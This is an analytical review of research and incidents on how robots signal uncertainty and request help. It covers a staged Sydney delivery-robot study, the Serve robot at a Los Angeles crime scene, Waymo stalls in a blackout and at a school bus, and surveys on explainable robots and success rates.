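In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove a white robot the size of a pavement delivery robot around their university campus in Sydney, with a sign on it saying "on delivery". It stopped at a puddle with leaves in it, and a pair of lenses like binoculars flipped open on its body. Anyone who bent down and looked through them saw a picture with the puddle highlighted, a sentence about what the robot was unsure of, and a request for help, which they could answer aloud.

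Two researchers staged the robot's doubt. They steered the robot, opened the lenses and chose its replies from a distance, and the puddle was safe to cross. The study can therefore show how people respond to a display of doubt, but not whether a robot would display doubt at the right moments.

Over 15.5 hours, Yu and colleagues counted 29 occasions on which people helped, 17 of them involving groups. They also estimated the number of people walking past, using 15 minutes of video from each location. The last column follows from their figures:

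| Location | Hours | Passers-by per minute | Occasions of help | Passers-by per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement by a faculty building | 6.5 | 7.3 | 14 | about 200 |
| Main path from public transport | 5.5 | 28.2 | 10 | about 930 |
| Courtyard | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5 | about 210 |

Most people walked past without noticing the robot. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu and Hoggenmüller, 2024), an earlier virtual-reality study with 24 participants, found that playful requests made people more willing to help a robot, but those participants were already paying attention to it. Even the distracted walkers in the hallway experiments had to get past the robot to finish their task, whereas the students in Sydney could ignore theirs.

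The few who looked through the lenses generally understood what they saw. On 27 of the 29 occasions, people read the display and helped accordingly, and on the other two they worked out the problem from the scene and cleared the path. (Elsewhere, the paper instead reports that all 29 looked in and two left without helping.) Most told the robot it was safe to go on. The display named the object the robot was unsure about, which a hesitating arm can't do, so people knew what to check.

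The signals on the outside of the robot worked much less well. After a slow start, the researchers added a flag that waved, turned as if searching, and nodded at individuals. Later they added a two-note beep. Twelve of the people who engaged with the robot said these cues had caught their attention, but nine of the twelve did not understand the cues as a request for help. People began to read the flag as a request only once the beep accompanied it.

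It's hard to tell how much the flag and beep helped. On the pavement, people helped 8 times in 3.5 hours without the flag and 6 times in 3 hours with it. On the main path, they helped 4 times in 2.5 hours with the flag alone and 6 times in 3 hours with the beep as well. Numbers this small could easily differ by chance, and people who saw others crouching at the lenses sometimes joined in, so the occasions were not independent.

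The researchers also interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot and left. Nine had not realised that it needed help. Some took the waving flag for a greeting, or the beep for a warning not to bump into it. Three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that the robot might be stuck but did nothing, mostly because they thought it was somebody else's property or felt unqualified to help. Clearer cues would therefore have helped only some of the people who left, because those who already understood the problem needed to know that they were allowed to help.

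Some passers-by correctly guessed that somebody was testing the robot and looked around for the person in charge. Four helpers said they had helped partly so that the robot could learn, though it had no learning software, and one mistakenly worried that somebody's delivery would be late. After the encounter, six people reported little change in their trust and one trusted the robot less, but ten trusted it more, partly because it seemed intelligent enough to recognise its own doubt. Two students or staff had in fact produced this behaviour using a gamepad and a laptop.

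### The police tape

In September 2022, a delivery robot in Los Angeles drove through a crime scene near Hollywood High School, where police were responding to a suspected shooting. William Gude, who runs a Twitter account that monitors the police, filmed the robot. According to IoT World Today's *Video Shows Self-Driving Delivery Robot Invading Crime Scene* (2022), the video shows the robot waiting at a taped-off corner until a bystander lifts the tape, then crossing the road towards a group of officers.

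Onlookers inferred a good deal from the robot's behaviour. Gude told Gizmodo (*Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*) that it kept trying to get round the tape "aggressively", while TechCrunch's journalist thought it looked confused (*This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have because humans told it to*, 2022). Many Twitter users concluded that automated vehicles can't cope with unexpected obstacles.

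According to the robot's maker, Serve Robotics, a person was driving. The company's policy was that a remote operator monitored and assisted the robot at every intersection, and took control when it couldn't find a way around an obstacle within 30 seconds. Ali Kashani, the chief executive, told TechCrunch that the operator paused at the tape, saw bystanders raise it, took this as a signal to proceed, and chose to continue. On this account, the failure was in a human's decision, and the hesitation that people read as the machine's confusion was at least partly the operator working out what to do.

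The operator also misread a cue. Gizmodo reports that a cameraman lifted the tape. He may have meant to invite the robot in, or only to stop it from pulling the tape down, and the operator, watching through the robot's cameras, had little evidence of which he meant. Serve said afterwards that it would write rules for when somebody waves a robot through a barrier.

All three reports rely on Serve for its account, and the company has an interest in blaming an operator because it sells self-driving robots. Kashani also said that "the robot did the right thing; it stopped", which leaves it unclear whether the software or the operator stopped first. Viewers could not have told from the video, since the robot would have looked the same either way. Three years later, Yu and colleagues repeated the first impression by opening their paper with this incident as an example of a robot that hesitated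 and then decided to cross.

### Stopped cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Videos showed cars at dark traffic signals with their hazard lights blinking, and Fortune (2025) reported that some had stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

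Waymo did not at first explain the delays, but others offered explanations. According to a photo caption in an early news report by Torres (2025), the car could not detect the traffic lights. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost mobile contact with the remote staff who advise them.

A few days later, Waymo gave its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company wrote that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in traffic. If this is right, the failure attributed to perception in the caption came later, when cars that had recognised the dark signals were still uncertain whether it was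 safe to go. The experts were closer, because the cars were waiting for remote help. The blackout had also disrupted mobile coverage, which Waymo's post doesn't mention, so lost connections may have contributed.

A robot that calculates whether to ask a question usually treats the penalty for asking as fixed. In a fleet, the penalty depends on how many other robots are asking. Suppose the remote staff for a fleet of driverless cars can answer 60 requests a minute, and requests rise to 90 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are in the queue, and the next one waits ten minutes. Each car's question is sensible by itself, but together the waiting cars fill the street. Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks with remote staff in its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

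People also had almost no way to tell why a car had stopped. Hazard lights are a familiar cue, but they show only that a car has stopped. The car might have been waiting for an answer, cut off from the network, or stuck behind another robotaxi, as an observer writing for Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noticed in the pictures. Later in the evening, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park.

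The consequences for emergency services were serious. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Even someone with an official number to call could not quickly find out what the cars were doing.

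Waymo's remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. At a hearing in March 2026, its director of product management said that the company could now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should shorten the stops, but it doesn't help people understand the ones that still happen. It also removes a human check, which is a loss only if the staff's answers are reliable.

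### A wrong answer from Michigan

The remote workers who assist driverless cars are not always reliable. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

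Here the software had stopped the car correctly, but the answer it received was wrong. Bystanders would have seen the car wait and then drive off, and could reasonably have concluded that it had not recognised the bus or had run out of patience. The report doesn't record what witnesses thought. The driver behind the Waymo also passed the bus, perhaps taking the Waymo's movement as a sign that the way was clear, but four other drivers had passed the bus before the Waymo moved. The investigation has not yet determined a probable cause.

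A robot that asks for help also has to decide how much weight to give the answer. Suppose the car had given a probability of 0.9 to the bus's signals being active, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability should be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = 0.32$$

which is far too high for a car to drive past children. These numbers are invented, and the report doesn't describe how Waymo's software weighs a reply against its own evidence. But on figures like these, the car should have asked again or stayed where it was.

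### Common ground

Two people who work together can leave a lot unsaid because each knows what the other knows. Researchers call this shared knowledge common ground, and the process of reaching it grounding. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, observed people working with a remote autonomous explorer over two years. They studied whether users reached an accurate, shared understanding of the robot's surroundings, plans and actions. The obstacles to this changed with the robot's level of autonomy, and high autonomy brought obstacles of its own.

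This finding matters more for robots that change their level of autonomy during a trip. Serve's robot drove itself along the pavement, but an operator supervised it at the corner. A neighbour who had learned over several months how the robot behaves would have needed a different mental model at the kerb, one that included what the operator could see from an office and had been told to do. The worker in Michigan had a similar problem, but as the remote person trying to understand the scene around the car. A yes-or-no question can work between two people looking at the same bus, but it is risky when one of them has only the information the car sends.

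A bystander has only a few seconds to build common ground with a robot, whereas the users in the 2007 study had two years. Bystanders often cannot ask questions, and they have no reason to expect to meet the same robot again. The lenses in Sydney gave people some of that common ground by bringing them down to the robot's height and showing them the object in question.

### Which encounters people record

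Gude told Gizmodo that he often came across delivery robots and generally found the encounters funny, but he became a source for the press because of one that drove into a crime scene. The other reported incidents were selected in the same way. People posted videos of Waymo cars blocking intersections, not of the cars crossing 7,000 dark signals. Six vehicles passed the school bus in Austin, five of them with human drivers, but the investigation concerns the sixth. These cases show that people can misread a stopped robot with serious results, but not how often this happens.

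Even the basic numbers are uncertain. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo counted 829 cars that operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Axios put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the larger figure probably counts stops rather than cars. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the regulator that San Francisco's records could not fully show how the cars affected the emergency response.

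Yu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by estimating how many people walked past as well as counting those who helped, but they had to stage the robot's uncertainty. A company that runs robots in public could do better by studying real stops. Its logs should record when each stop began and whether the robot was waiting for an answer, blocked, disconnected or under an operator's control. Researchers could ask people nearby why they thought the robot had stopped, before anyone explained, and compare the answers with the logs. To test a new light or message, they could switch it on for a random half of the stops.

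## Surveys and literature reviews

People's reactions to a delivery robot at a puddle are a poor guide to how they would react to a driverless taxi at a dark junction, because the two have little in common. Researchers use literature reviews to look for patterns across many robots, and surveys to ask people what they would want a robot to explain.

### Thirty-two papers

Wallkötter and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2009 to 2019. They took their search terms from the keywords of papers they already knew, and found 263 papers. The two main authors judged each paper separately, discussed the ones they disagreed about, and kept 32. They most often excluded papers for being off topic, such as those about making robots more expressive without explaining anything.

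The review sorts the results into three outcomes. Robustness means avoiding failures in the interaction, and researchers often measure it by counting how often people and robots reach their goal. Trust covers people's willingness to agree with the robot, their confidence about its inner workings and their agreement with its plan. Researchers measure these with questionnaires. Efficiency is how quickly the task gets done. One paper can count towards several outcomes.

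| Outcome | Improved | No significant difference | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 10 papers | 1 | 3 |
| Trust | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 2 |

No paper reported a negative effect. Wallkötter and colleagues conclude that explainability clearly builds trust in virtual agents, with some support for physical robots, and that it can prevent failures. They suggest that efficiency results are mixed because the time people spend taking in an explanation cancels out the time saved by making fewer mistakes. (The table may be slightly too favourable. Their text cites a study by Boyce and colleagues as finding no significant effect on robustness, but the table lists it only as a success for trust.)

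Seventeen of the papers used speech or text, ten used movement, and none used beeps or other wordless sounds. The tally is therefore better evidence about robots that explain themselves in words than about robots that show their goals through movement.

### Why counting papers is weak evidence

A count gives every positive result the same weight, however small the effect. The 2013 reaching videos, in which the type of path accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores, would have counted as much as a study in which a robot halved people's mistakes. A count can also make mixed results look simpler than they are. Huang and colleagues' study of how a car can show its priorities counts as one of the ten successes for robustness, although most of their models of human limitations did no better than a model of a perfect reasoner.

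A non-significant result doesn't show that explanations made no difference. Suppose explanations do save time, but each study is so small that it has only a 40 per cent chance of detecting the saving. About three of the seven studies would then find a significant improvement, which is the number in the table. Reading time may well cancel out some of the benefit, but the mixed results could also come from small samples.

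For robustness, the results are almost too consistent. Ten of the 11 papers that ran a test found an improvement. If each had had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, the probability of at least ten successes would have been

$$\frac{11 + 1}{2^{11}} \approx 0.006$$

Either these studies were much better at detecting improvements than that, or something inflated the count. Researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. Some papers may also have measured several things and been counted as successes because one improved. If a paper has three independent measures, each with a 50 per cent chance of reaching significance, at least one will do so 88 per cent of the time.

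A meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes instead of counting papers, would be difficult here because the studies used very different robots and tasks, and many researchers wrote their own questionnaires. The meaning of "accuracy" also varies between studies. Wallkötter and colleagues note that in one paper it means how well the robot performed after a person had taught it, and in another how well people *thought* they could predict the robot's next move. They count the second as a measure of trust.

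### Trust without understanding

A rise in trust doesn't show that people inferred the robot's goal correctly. People who realise that its arm is heading for the wrong mug should trust it less, as they should when they learn that it is unsure.

In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish trust, which is the person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which depends on the robot. Trust also varies with the person and the situation, so researchers can't infer one from the other. They argue that designers should aim for "justified trust", where the robot's abilities meet people's expectations and it tells them enough to understand its behaviour. They also warn that large language models can produce convincing explanations that are not faithful. This is a position paper without an experiment, but it gives a good reason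 not to count the nine successes for trust as successes for understanding. An explanation that raised trust made things worse if people already trusted the robot too much.

### What people want to know

The tally stops in 2019, before researchers began using large language models to let robots answer almost any question. More recently, researchers have focused less on whether explanations help in general and more on which explanations people need.

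*A Taxonomy of Explanation Types and Need Indicators in Human–Agent Collaborations* (Wachowiak et al., 2024) is a scoping review based on searches of Scopus, IEEE and ACM. It maps what researchers have studied and doesn't estimate how well it works. Wachowiak and colleagues distinguish explanations of the robot's own workings, such as "I took this mug because I heard 'right'", from assistive explanations, which help the person with their task, such as "that mug is too hot to hold without the handle". Most of the research on goals and beliefs concerns the robot's own workings, but the assistive explanation is more useful to someone about to pick up the hot mug.

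Wachowiak and colleagues also review what creates the need for an explanation. They sort the causes into the robot's behaviour, the person's state of mind and factors outside both. For example, the robot may reach for an unexpected mug, the person may look confused, or a child may have swapped the mugs. The distinction matters to designers because a robot could detect its own change of plan from its software, but would have to detect confusion from a face or voice, which is much less reliable.

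*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) surveyed 100 participants, who saw 15 videos and 7 written descriptions of robots doing housework and produced 1,893 questions that they might ask the robots. The researchers sorted these into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. Most research on explainable robots deals with why-questions, such as why a robot cleaned one room and not another, but the participants also asked about simple details of how the robot was doing a task and about what it would do in hypothetical situations.

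Participants asked less often how the robot would handle difficult situations and make sure it behaved correctly, but they ranked these questions as the most important for a robot to be able to answer. A developer who looked only at a log of everyday questions could easily give them too little attention. People who described themselves as novices also asked different questions from more experienced users, so a robot tested only with engineers may be poorly prepared to answer its buyers' questions.

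However, people wrote these questions after looking at videos and descriptions. With a real robot holding a hot drink, they might ask fewer questions and ask them more urgently.

People also have preferences about when a robot should explain itself. Han and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of robots, and about half of the participants wanted the robot to explain unexpected events as they happened. Rossi, Coppola and colleagues report this result in *Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST) for Robot's Behaviour Legibility* and add that only a small percentage preferred an explanation beforehand. They also cite an experiment by Stange and Kopp (2021), in which people found a robot's behaviour less desirable if it explained itself before acting instead of afterwards. Robots may still need to explain themselves beforehand when there is a risk of collision, which viewers of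 a video don't face.

### How people read a success rate

Questions about difficult situations are partly about how often the robot fails. Developers of robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained for many tasks, usually report this as a success rate. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how people who are not roboticists interpret these rates.

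They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11, mostly for failing checks or not finishing. Each participant judged 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door. Before each task, they saw a picture of the robot and some combination of four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate at this task;
- its estimate of how it was most likely to fail;
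- its past success rate at a similar task;
- a description of how it had failed at the similar task.

Every participant saw all 16 possible combinations, including the one with no information. The estimates presented as the robots' own were recorded results from published tests, not from the robots themselves, so participants never saw a robot that was badly wrong about its own abilities. Participants then watched the robot succeed or fail, with the outcome drawn at random according to its real success rate.

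Participants were more comfortable with the robot and trusted it more when its success rate was higher. Sheidlower and colleagues conclude that non-experts use success rates as experts expect. This is a low standard, because a person who took 60 per cent to mean "nearly always" and 90 per cent to mean "always" would meet it.

The accuracy of people's predictions is a harder test. The researchers counted participants as predicting success if they agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed, and as predicting failure otherwise. Only seeing the robot's estimated success rate made these predictions significantly more accurate, and participants who saw it were right 61.9 per cent of the time. But the average success rate across the tasks was about 66 per cent, so always predicting success would have been more accurate. The scoring partly explains this, because it counted neutral answers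 as predictions of failure. Still, the result doesn't show that people can use a success rate to predict well.

Participants may also have been overconfident. When they were most confident that the robot would succeed, the displayed estimate averaged only about 76 per cent. Sheidlower and colleagues call this a potential miscalibration. Their caution is reasonable, because participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale rather than giving a probability. Someone who strongly agreed that they were confident may just have meant that three successes in four was good enough. That rate would be too low for the mugs in the earlier example, where the person should check the robot's choice whenever its chance of being right is below 90 per cent, even if the wrong mug is empty.

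The published figures can also be less informative than they look. In the paper's bottle-of-tea illustration, the robot estimates a 20 per cent chance of success, although it has succeeded at a similar task four times out of five. That record is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. Similarity is also a matter of judgement. Three members of the researchers' laboratory had to decide which tasks were most alike, and 19 participants said their use of past results depended on how similar the tasks were.

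Most respondents found each of the four pieces of information useful, from 63 per cent for the estimated failure to 84 per cent for the past success rate. The failure descriptions didn't make people more comfortable with the robot, but their main purpose is to help people prepare. For example, a person who knows that a robot may drop a vase can stand ready to catch it.

When asked what else they would like to know, 38 participants wanted more of the same kinds of information. Others asked about the robot's strength, dexterity and sensors, how fast it worked, how serious its failures were and whether it could recover from them. Thirty participants preferred the robot's own estimates, and 31 preferred real results. A designer could show both, but would have to help people decide what to believe when the two disagree, as they do for the bottle of tea.

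Sheidlower and colleagues also questioned 14 people who had watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university building. The arm sometimes missed a can or dropped one. These participants again found all the information useful, but they thought more about their own homes. One worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor, and others asked how much space the robot would take up. A success rate counts a dropped can and a can left on the table as the same failure, even though a dropped can could break a tile.

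### Ways of measuring understanding

The most direct way to test claims about how people infer a robot's goals is to ask them what the robot is trying to do, or what it will do next, and compare their answers with the truth.

Rossi and colleagues tried to create a standard test of legibility by adapting a psychological test in which people arrange pictures to tell a story. Their 86 participants watched shuffled clips from 12 videos of robots, put the clips in order, and then said what the robot intended and what it would do next. The order was worth up to six points, and each answer was worth one.

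The test's items gave very consistent results (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.97). Scores correlated moderately with the picture test (0.33) but not with tests of general cognition or abstract reasoning. However, six of the eight points are for ordering clips, which people can often do just by knowing how objects work. For example, a robot must open a bottle before pouring from it, whatever it intends to do with the drink. The correlation with the picture test may partly reflect the same skill at ordering events.

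The two questions test inference better than the total score does. But the examiner corrected any mistakes in the order before asking these questions, so the answers show what people understood after seeing the whole sequence, not how early they recognised the goal. The videos also came from YouTube, so the "correct" intention was the researchers' interpretation of the footage, not a record from the robot's software.

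Participants scored significantly lower on videos with written explanations, the opposite of the successes in the 2021 tally, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that explanations helped with humanoid robots. But the videos with and without explanations showed different robots doing different tasks. The video with the lowest average score had explanations, but it also had a long sequence of clips and, the researchers suspect, a poor viewpoint and lighting. To find out whether the explanations lowered the scores, they would need to show the same videos with and without them.

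*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) collects measures of whether people understand how well a robot can do a task. It divides the interaction into four stages. The robot assesses its own ability and communicates the result, the person interprets it, and the robot observes how the person responds. Different measures suit each stage. For example, researchers can compare the robot's predicted completion time with the actual time, time how long a message takes, or record how often the person steps in.

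The inference claim concerns the stage at which the person interprets the robot's message. Norton and colleagues divide this stage into perceiving the message, comprehending it and using it to anticipate what will happen. Suppose a robot says that it is unlikely to pick up a large screw. A listener can repeat the sentence, know which screw it refers to, and still try to help by standing the screw on its end, which won't work because the screw is too big for the gripper. Asking the listener what will happen if somebody turns the screw round would reveal this mistake, but asking them to repeat the message would not.

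Norton and colleagues also list "congruity", the similarity between the person's and the robot's expectations. Congruity differs from correct inference because a person can understand what the robot expects and still disagree, as some people who rejected Pepper's correction may have done.

The measures differ in how directly they test the inference claim:

| Measure | Direct test? | Main weakness |
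|---|---|---|
| Naming the robot's goal | Yes | People can guess if there are few options |
| Predicting its next action | Yes for actions, sometimes for goals | Several goals can lead to the same action |
| Task success or speed | No | The robot may succeed whatever the person thinks |
| Questionnaires about trust or clarity | No | People can be confident and wrong |
| Total score on Rossi's test | Only partly | Most points are for ordering clips |
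| Norton's measures of a robot's proficiency | Only those that check people's expectations | Many concern the robot or the message alone |

Researchers who test which goal people infer by asking them to predict the robot's next action have to time the question carefully. While the hand is still moving towards the gap between the mugs, "it will keep moving forward" is correct for both goals. The answer only reveals the inferred goal if the question is asked when the two paths separate.

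Task success is particularly easy to overrate as a test of how well people understand a robot, because the robot often succeeds without their help. Suppose a robot picks the right mug 90 per cent of the time, and the person can correct every mistake they recognise. The overall success rate is then 95 per cent if people recognise half of the mistakes and 100 per cent if they recognise all of them, a difference that a small study could easily miss. Stopping the arm when it has chosen wrongly and asking people which mug it is taking would reveal the difference with far fewer participants.
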